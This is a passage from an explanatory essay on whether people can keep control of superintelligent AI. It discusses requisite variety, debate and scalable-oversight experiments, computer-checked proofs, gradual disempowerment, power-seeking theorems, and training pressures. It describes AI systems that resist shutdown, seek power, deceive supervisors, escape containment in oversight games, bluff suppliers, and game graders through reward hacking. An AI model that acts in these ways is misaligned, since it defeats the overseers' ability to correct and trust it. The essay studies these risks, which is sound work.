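The dispatcher's 12 troubles have a variety of about 3.58 bits, and her three responses have about 1.58 bits. The difference is 2 bits, which corresponds to four outcomes. The actual number of outcomes may be higher, because her responses may not suit the troubles she meets.

Ashby stressed that his law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment. It describes the possible ways to arrange entries in a table, so no invention will overturn it. He also applied it to dictators, reckoning that Hitler's own capacity to regulate Germany was that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total.

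The law implies that people could not hold everything a superintelligence did to a single result, because it could do far more things than they have responses to. This seems to support those who think a superintelligence is uncontrollable, but people would rarely need to control it that tightly.

### Why the controller can be less intelligent

Ashby's law is about the number of available responses, not intelligence. It also allows for more than one acceptable outcome. If the dispatcher's four outcomes are delivery at nine, ten, eleven and noon, and the customers only want their parcels in the morning, she has succeeded completely. Similarly, a hospital that asks an AI to design an antibiotic doesn't need to control which of a million molecules it picks, as long as the drug works and is safe.

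People can also keep disturbances from having an effect, so that no response is needed. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of the principle, calls this buffering and subtracts a further term for it. A well-insulated house stays warm through most changes in the weather before the thermostat does anything. If each of the dispatcher's responses gave the same outcome for two kinds of trouble, the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. For an AI, the equivalent might be a laboratory with no internet connection, which would block a million different messages as easily as one.

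The most important way for people to control something beyond their own capacity is to use other machines. Ashby noted that someone can build a regulator with a greater capacity than their own. The F-16 fighter is unstable at low speeds, and neither a pilot nor the engineers who built its flight computer could correct it fast enough by hand. The computer makes the corrections many times a second while the pilot decides where to fly.

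But they did know what stable flight looked like. Ashby pointed out that making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, because the maker has to select the right machine from all those she could have made. Picking one trustworthy AI supervisor out of 10,000 candidates takes about 13 bits of information about which one is trustworthy, and a test that all 10,000 pass provides none of that information.

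The dispatcher also knows what each of her responses will do. Ashby took the table of outcomes as given, but people dealing with a superintelligence might not know what it contains. They might shut down a power station to stop the system and find that it had moved its work elsewhere a week earlier.

The law also treats all disturbances alike, but an opponent would choose among them. A company with a good response to 99 out of 100 kinds of trouble will do very well against the weather, because only chance would make snow block the one road without an alternative. A hostile system would look for that road. So a controller can be much less intelligent than the thing it controls when that thing is indifferent, like the weather, or on its side, like a flight computer. The advantage in intelligence becomes decisive when the system has a reason to search for trouble the controller can't handle.

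### Tracking and tracing

Chin and colleagues ask whether people get what they aim for, whereas Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) is about whether people are responsible for what a machine does. The paper deals with autonomous weapons, which many governments want to keep under "meaningful human control" but haven't agreed on what that means. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision to fire, but he controls very little. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

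A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes with people's relevant moral reasons and with the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can get the right result without meeting this condition. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise hold its fire in every test that included children because it was responding to the playgrounds where all those tests took place.

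The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the time. A drunk driver can't control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

A superintelligence might meet the tracking condition better than any simple machine. A landmine can't tell a child from a soldier, but a more intelligent weapon could, and could hold its fire. The tracing condition would be much harder to meet. If officials approved a plan for the electricity grid that no engineer could fully understand, we would know from their signatures whom to blame, but nobody would have understood what they were approving.

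Tracing is also neither necessary nor sufficient for being in control. The grid might run perfectly for decades on a plan nobody understood, reliably supplying the country with electricity. An army might have weapons that met both conditions and still lose the war.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals. It may also track the reasons of its designers or legislators instead of those of its user. An AI that perfectly followed the wishes of the company that owned it would be under human control, but most people would have no say in what it did.

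### Ants who get what they want

A machine that reliably did what people wanted might still serve them badly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

In the first of seven imagined memoirs, a human builds a bridge for his colony and rushes off to spear an anteater, which matters more to him than his own safety. Later the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant had any use for it, so they go on with their tasks while the colonies collapse.

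Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed more of them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans who may only do things an ant would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the others but can't use a fungicide.

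In the last memoir, a council works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop faster. By then the humans are acting mostly on their own theories about ants rather than on what the ants wish.

The ants in the first memoir control their bridges but not their survival. The fungus might have killed them even without humans around, so they lose the help that humans could have given. People have an advantage over ants in that they can ask for things they don't understand. A patient who has never heard of bacteria can ask a doctor to make her well and know in a week whether the treatment worked. If a superintelligence could cure cancer by a method no human could understand, people could still set the goal and check the result.

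This works less well when people don't know what to think of the result. Suppose a superintelligence offered people a way to live for a thousand years that would also change what it was like to love someone, in a way no human language could express. They could ask it to do whatever they would want if they understood, but that would put it in the position of the council.

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have in mind AI that surpasses people by less than people surpass ants. Their methods may work well for such systems. He doubts that people could learn to follow everything a true superintelligence understood, and notes that they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it.

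### When the goals change

A machine could also make people's goals easier to achieve by changing the goals. Suppose a widow wants to learn Italian and see more of her grandchildren, and asks an AI assistant to help fill her days. The assistant's makers have trained it to keep her satisfied. The lessons frustrate her and the visits often fall through, but she enjoys the quizzes the assistant offers instead. Five years later she wants quizzes more than anything else, and the assistant gives them to her every day.

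Taken literally, Chin and colleagues' definition implies that the widow is now more in control than before, because she sets attainable goals and nearly always achieves them. They do discuss goals that shift over time, as when extreme videos gradually draw someone into an extremist group, and they count this as a failure when the new goals are unattainable or threaten higher ones. But if the widow no longer cares about seeing her grandchildren, she may have no higher goal left that the quizzes could threaten.

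The definition must also require that the goals be the person's own if it is to explain what has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that has a similar condition. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was her own, which excludes brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging.

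It is hard to say where influence of this kind begins, because other people help shape everyone's goals. A teacher who gives a pupil a love of Latin has changed what the pupil wants, and few people would object. Perhaps the difference is that the pupil would still be glad if he learned how she had done it, while the widow might be appalled. But a persuasive enough system could get the widow to approve of its methods too, so what she says afterwards is weak evidence. It would be better to ask her at the start which changes she would welcome, or to compare her with similar people who never used the assistant.

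### Losing control to nobody

The makers of the widow's assistant wanted satisfied customers, and neither they nor the assistant had to want power over her. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways in which people can lose power. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power, and he concentrates on cases where the powerful party actually uses it. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for example because one can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity as a whole losing all influence over how civilisation develops.

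People could lose control of civilisation's future without being dominated or living badly. If AI systems left people most of the Earth's resources and settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live very well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became. People could also starve without being dominated. An AI would have a reason to dominate them only if it were strong enough to command them but still needed their labour or feared what they might do. A much stronger system might just take the resources it wanted.

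Bales mainly focuses on what would happen if AI systems seized power, and he considers the case for expecting radical disempowerment to be speculative. But he notes that AI could also make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, and that many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect as one with vast ambitions. Unlike domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement can happen without anyone seeking them.

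Chin and colleagues give small examples of such losses, including courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check. In Ashby's terms, judges face more disturbances but have no more responses than before. The courts lose some control over who wins a case without any AI gaining it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a much larger version. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people, much as Freestone says of rulers. As AI replaces workers, taxpayers and soldiers more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. These changes can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies will tend to write laws that suit them, and the companies can then replace more people.

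Human beings could well go on owning the companies for a long time, so that control would only pass from some people to others. That would matter a great deal to the people who lost out. But competition would press the owners, like Aguirre's slow executive, to leave decisions to AI. They might end up very rich but with little choice about how to run their companies.

Voters could still tax the automated companies and share out the money, so the process isn't inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. A country could check that it can still manage without AI by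 making its engineers run the grid without it for a week every year.

### Governing the conditions

The delivery company sets rules and pays bonuses so that its drivers, who make their own decisions, will usually do what it needs. Chin and colleagues think people might keep control of what they care about in a similar way, without directly controlling AI systems. They cite Watson and Brezovec, who call control over complex systems a fantasy and want people to shape the conditions in which such systems operate instead. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping those conditions is a form of control if it reliably brings about what people want.

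A central bank can usually keep average prices from rising too fast by changing one interest rate, without setting the price of anything in the shops. Governments might control AI in a similar way, by deciding what a system may own, which laboratories and weapons it may connect to, and who pays when it does harm. They might also forbid any one system from running more than a fifth of the country's hospitals, so that others could always take over.

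None of these rules requires anyone to understand each decision an AI makes. Limits on access prevent whole classes of problems in advance. Unlike an off switch, a rule that maintains human engineers' skills protects people against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Both sides could accept much of this. Supporters of command could call it command, and Aguirre could agree that people can be in control without steering every act. They would still disagree about whether people could make the conditions hold against a system much more capable than themselves. Drivers obey the company's rules partly because they can't rewrite them, but a superintelligence might well help write its own, since governments would want the best advice available. Breaches would also be hard to detect, since the system might mislead its supervisors.

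## Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Foragers could restrain a bully partly because they could see what he was doing, and a minister can check one virologist's advice against another's because no virologist is far ahead of all the rest. People governing a superintelligence would have neither advantage. They would have to judge the work of a system that knew far more than they did, perhaps with help from other AI systems that they would also have to judge. The best reason to think this is possible comes from mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

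### Checking what one could not do

Anyone who tries to factor 1,022,117 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which works. Checking that 1,009 × 1,013 gives the right number takes only one multiplication, so a schoolchild could check a supercomputer's answer this way.

Some true answers have no short proof of this kind, but a judge may still be able to check them by asking questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover without trusting it. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. She will always know if the colours differ, but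 otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she answers correctly in 20 rounds, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see it himself.

This method turned out to be extremely powerful. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier with modest computing time can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. ("Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

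In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for AI. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose an AI accountant reports that 1,024 receipts come to £50,000, and a rival AI says this is wrong. The judge has no time to add up all the receipts, so she asks the accountant for the totals of the first 512 and the last 512. If those two figures add up to £50,000 and the overall total is false, at least one of them must be false. The rival picks a half with a false total, the accountant splits it again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can read.

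If the accountant's total was false, a rival who knows where the errors are will win. If it was true, the rival has to dispute a receipt that the accountant reported correctly. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a debate can settle the same range of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs. Most computer scientists believe that a judge who reads only one written argument can settle a much smaller range.

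The result holds only if the rival can find the false half and the judge makes no mistake about the receipt. Arguments about whether to raise interest rates don't divide as neatly as a pile of receipts. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which an argument was so long and tangled that the honest side couldn't locate the error it knew must be there, which left the judge with nothing small enough to check.

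### Forty-three million lines

Mathematics is where weak judges have come closest to checking a much stronger worker. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. In September 2026 Anthropic used it to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, expert readers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed another year to repair it.

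Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument with only occasional mathematical instructions from a person. The proof is 13 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 150 days, but mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true without reading the proof.

A month later Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 more noteworthy problems. The most substantial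 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lean's checker has no insight into group theory, but producing a proof it would accept exposed mistakes that had stayed in print through decades of expert reading.

People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but a different mistake could make a statement easier to prove than the intended one, and Lean would accept a proof of it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers,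 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

The Fermat statement is short, and Anthropic confirmed by computer that it matched the version in Mathlib, a library that experts check by hand. Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. Lean, the proof checker, has also had a bug that could have let a false proof through. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort of this kind but think a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

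So with the checker, most of the human work goes into the statement instead of the proof. This saves a lot of work when the statement takes one line, but much less when people ask whether a plan for the electricity grid will do serious harm. As with the AI-designed drug, they would first need an accurate model and a precise definition of harm.

### Trust without understanding

Even a perfect check of a proof can leave the judge without an understanding of it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal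 of understanding. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) says mathematicians want both certainty that a result is true and ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They used to get both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding much of it, but AI can now provide the certainty without the ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always built on theorems they don't fully understand. He is right about individuals. An engineer who relies on a textbook theorem has as much control over whether her dam holds as she would if she could prove the theorem. A checked result that nobody understands can therefore help people achieve their goals as well as one they do understand.

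Trust without understanding is less help with setting goals. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they tend to ask for the wrong thing. A health ministry might get a checked answer about how to share out hospital beds, when someone who understood the problem would have seen that it needed to reduce the number of patients instead. Such trust therefore seems to be enough for control over things that people already know how to ask for. It also works better while somebody understands the theorem and can help when it turns out not to fit the case. If only AI systems understood it, people would also have to ask them what had gone wrong.

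### When there is no proof to check

Most work has no checker like Lean. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a guard, typically the weaker player, tries to catch or contain an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player 400 points ahead of another should win about ten games out of eleven. From lines fitted to the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability:

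| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other figures are also poor, though very uncertain. In the code games actually played, even the strongest attackers did no better than about 50% against the weakest guards, so the 10% estimate relies heavily on the fitted lines. The models were also only role-playing deception, as Engels and colleagues had instructed.

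These estimates already allow for checking in stages, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Stages help in games where guards have the advantage over opponents of equal ability, but every stage has to succeed. Engels and colleagues add that people would have to repeat the process for later systems, so even a small risk of failure each time would add up. The same would be true of Carlsmith's plan to have each generation of AI help make the next one safe.

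Earlier experiments with debate had more hopeful results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read, and debate raised their accuracy to 88%, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had verified evidence to use. In later studies without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. In a different experiment, in 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model. That was encouraging for training, but it didn't provide a way for the weaker model to check which of GPT-4's answers were right.

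### Judges of 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, that tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in short turns for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, to see whether debate could correct it.

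Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%). So hearing both sides helped, at least for people who had started out misinformed. But 57.6% is still not much better than guessing, and it is too low to rely on for safety checks.

Combining the votes of weak judges can make them more accurate. If 101 people were each right 57.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. Real judges who read the same debate tend to fall for the same bad argument, so voting helps them much less. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes in small groups and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of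 the time.

Companies will want AI judges because people are slow and expensive, but debate helped these judges less. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, had no clear effect on most of the other models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. On panels of three copies of the same model, a lone dissenting judge switched its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On panels of seven judges drawn from several models, judges in the minority were more likely to switch towards the right answer than away from it. This supports the idea that overseers should differ from one another. Their number mattered less here, since going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

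Debate may be more useful for training a system than for judging it afterwards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which an AI judge assigns the rewards, which a model can learn to earn without doing the task properly. Extra turns of argument helped more when the judge was weaker. When one model proposed a solution, another criticised it and the first replied, training with a deliberately weakened judge worked nearly as well as training with a normal judge and no reply. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debate training made models better at mathematics and also taught them to exploit the judge.

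### People and machines together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, teams of humans and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This falls short of the common hope that a human and an AI will do better together than either would alone, because each will catch the other's mistakes.

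How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which of them was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, apparently because the people were also bad at knowing when to trust the AI. Teams of people and AI also tended to do better at creating things than at making decisions, and oversight consists mostly of decisions.

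These experiments used the AI of 2023 or earlier, but later studies have mostly found the same thing. In a trial also published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, which did not significantly improve the people's accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that results for human–AI teams vary greatly with the task, so there are surely jobs where a person still adds something. But as AI gets better than people at more tasks, more teams will resemble the one judging hotel reviews.

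### The cost of a veto

Giving a person the last word over a more accurate AI creates a dilemma. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about loans and gets 950 right, while a bank manager would get 800 right. If she overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the bank gets only 800 right. If she never overrules it, the bank gets 950 right, but her review has no effect on the decisions.

She can improve on 950 only if she is right more than half the times she overrules the AI. If she overrules it 20 times and is right in 15 of them, she fixes 15 mistakes and makes 5, so the bank gets 960. If she overrules it 100 times and is right in 30, the bank gets 910. She therefore needs to be able to tell which cases she is right about, which is a different skill from being right often. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

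The case for a weaker judge is stronger when the judge can only veto actions because, as in the off-switch game, even a poor judge is worth having when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If missing a disaster is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, it is worth stopping the AI whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%. People therefore lose much less by controlling a superior system if they only stop dangerous and irreversible acts and leave ordinary decisions to the AI. But the supervisor must still recognise which acts carry a 1% chance of disaster.

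A veto can matter even if nobody uses it. American presidents can often get a bill changed by threatening to veto it. But no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and the monarch doesn't control what Parliament passes. A veto gives control only if its holder would use it when needed, and long periods without errors make that less likely. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who supervises an excellent AI is also looking for something rare, and will probably get worse at the job as the AI improves.

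Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. Companies could similarly plant known errors in an AI's work and count how many the reviewers caught. That would show whether the reviewers were checking the work or only signing off on it. The test would be less informative for a superintelligence, whose worst mistakes might be of a kind that nobody knew how to plant.

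## Whether AI would seek power without having evolved to

People are bad at spotting an AI system's rare faults, and this matters more if the system has a reason to hide them. Airport screeners who missed a third of all weapons would do little harm if nobody tried to smuggle one. LeCun and Zador don't expect AI to seek power, because it has no ancestors who fought for rank. But power-seeking could have sources other than evolution. A system might seek power because it helps with almost any other goal, competition between developers might favour systems that take power, or training might teach the habit directly.

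### What almost any goal needs

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Like Russell's coffee robot, it would do these things to win more games, not out of ambition or malice.

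In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom turned this into a general thesis about instrumental goals, such as survival, greater intelligence, better technology, more resources and keeping one's present goals. Hinton relies on the last of these when he predicts that a caring machine would refuse to edit out its care.

Nearly everyone finds money useful, yet few people rob banks. Most think it would be wrong, and many of the rest expect to get caught. So the argument that an AI would seek power because power is useful also has to assume that the AI is willing to take what it has no right to and that it expects to succeed. A superintelligence would often have good reason to expect success, so its other values would be the main thing that could hold it back.

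Whether an AI would seek power also depends on the size of its goal. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has no obvious need to control large resources. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be quite certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep gathering resources to check. That is true of a machine whose only goal is certainty. If its goal also gave even slight weight to saving effort, it would stop counting fairly soon.

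The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls the argument from usefulness weak and speculative. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. A car's navigation system can work out that a journey needs more petrol without trying to buy any. We can infer that a system will do what helps its goal only if it searches widely for ways to reach that goal and then acts on what it finds. This objection was stronger when most AI systems only answered questions. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours and choose their own methods, and customers pay for them because they find ways around obstacles.

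### One ending or three

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple example, an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to one end state, and the second leads to a choice of three. If the four end states have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the second door three times in four.

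If the first door means letting people switch the agent off, and the second means staying on and reaching one of three end states, then staying on is the best plan for three-quarters of random goals. With 99 end states behind the second door, the share rises to 99%.

The result doesn't really depend on chance. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value lies behind the second door. Turner and colleagues proved something similar for a large class of situations. For most ways of assigning values, the best choice keeps more options open.

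They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. But gaining power in this sense isn't always the best plan, because it can be a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is best with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from a big airport than from her local station, but she shouldn't go to the airport if she wants to visit the next town.

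The theorem is also a limited guide to real machines. It describes agents that always choose the best possible plan, which no trained system does. It counts all possible goals equally, while developers try hard to produce some goals and avoid others. If training made being off when told the best outcome under nine in ten of the goals the agent might end up with, the agent would choose the first door nine times in ten, however many end states lay behind the second. The number of end states also depends on what the agent cares about. If the three behind the second door differed only in wall colour, and the agent didn't care about colour, they would count as one, and its chance of preferring the second door would fall to a half.

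Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly addressed this in 2022 by showing that agents don't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. Many kinds of decision-maker have a similar tendency, as long as changing some setting can redirect them from one goal to another. But their result doesn't tell us which goals training will produce.

Two philosophers have examined how much results like these show. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that offer more options later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his findings give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argued that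 the leading theorems fall well short of establishing that AI would disempower humanity.

They are right about the theorems, since keeping one's options open is a very mild form of power-seeking. A student does it when she puts off choosing her main subject. But the theorems do show that a mind could have a reason to seek power without having evolved. The agent in the two-door example has no past, and most goals would still give it a reason to avoid the off switch.

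### Breeding by competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI is itself evolving by natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he pointed out that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary and pass on their traits, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

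Suppose that two firms sell AI agents that buy supplies for shops. One firm's agent never misleads a supplier. The other's bluffs, and gets prices 5% lower. Shops switch to the second agent, and the next generation of agents is modelled on it, although nobody set out to breed a liar. Armies face similar pressure if waiting for human approval makes their weapons slower than the enemy's. Hendrycks expects many rounds of such competition to produce agents that replace people, deceive them and gain power. (Lo and Zhao's model suggests that selection could also favour helping people, if people reward it reliably enough.)

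Boudry wrote a reply, *The Selfish Machine*, with the philosopher Simon Friederich, who worries about AI far more than he does. *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made animals selfish. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a summary of a talk by Boudry, compares AI to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. On this view, the way developers shape AI is closer to breeding than to natural selection in the wild.

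Breeding can change an animal's behavior quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes, choosing the ones that were least hostile to people. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked their keepers like dogs. Belyaev's institute later bred a second line for aggression, and those foxes attacked the bars of their cages when anyone came near. People can breed an animal to be gentle, but only if they select for gentleness. Hendrycks points out that companies select AI partly for profit and armies select it for victory. Even intelligent buyers may still choose an AI agent that bluffs.

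Breeders also get traits they did not choose. People who liked flat faces bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. And unlike a fox bred for tameness, an AI system might be able to work out what its developers are looking for and behave that way until they give it more freedom.

Domestication is the better comparison for now, because people decide which systems to train, sell and delete. The comparison would become weaker if AI systems took over more of those decisions, or copied themselves onto computers that nobody was watching. Domestication can be reversed in animals too, as with dingoes, which are wild descendants of domestic dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that truly Darwinian evolution, with nobody in charge of the breeding, would be dangerous.

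### Learning from what people write

Language models might also pick up rivalry and ambition from the human writing they first learn to predict. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea by varying the amount of text about AI in a model's training data. Adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly made the model behave worse, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

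This result supports those who doubt that AI must seek power, since the model learned good conduct from text as readily as bad. But the experiment varied only the text about machines, not the text about kings and generals, so it remains unclear how much a model learns from accounts of ordinary human rivalry.

Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the attempts. Whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. This resembles selection too, but among one model's habits instead of among rival systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which habits will spread. The boost that a habit gets from one batch of attempts is

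Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the habit, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training method. A habit that appears in half of all attempts and has an average advantage of 0.1 gets a boost of 0.05 times the constant. A habit that appears in one attempt in a hundred gets only 0.02, even if its advantage is 2. So a rare trick can pay very well and still spread slowly at first, although it speeds up as it becomes more common.

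The Beam researchers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. They found that a habit's initial frequency and how much the reward favored it together predicted how its frequency would change better than initial frequency alone. If this holds for other models, developers could look for a tendency to grab access or evade checks while it is still rare, and change the reward before it spreads.

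### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that making training more varied without changing its amount will favour strategies that work everywhere. One of these is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

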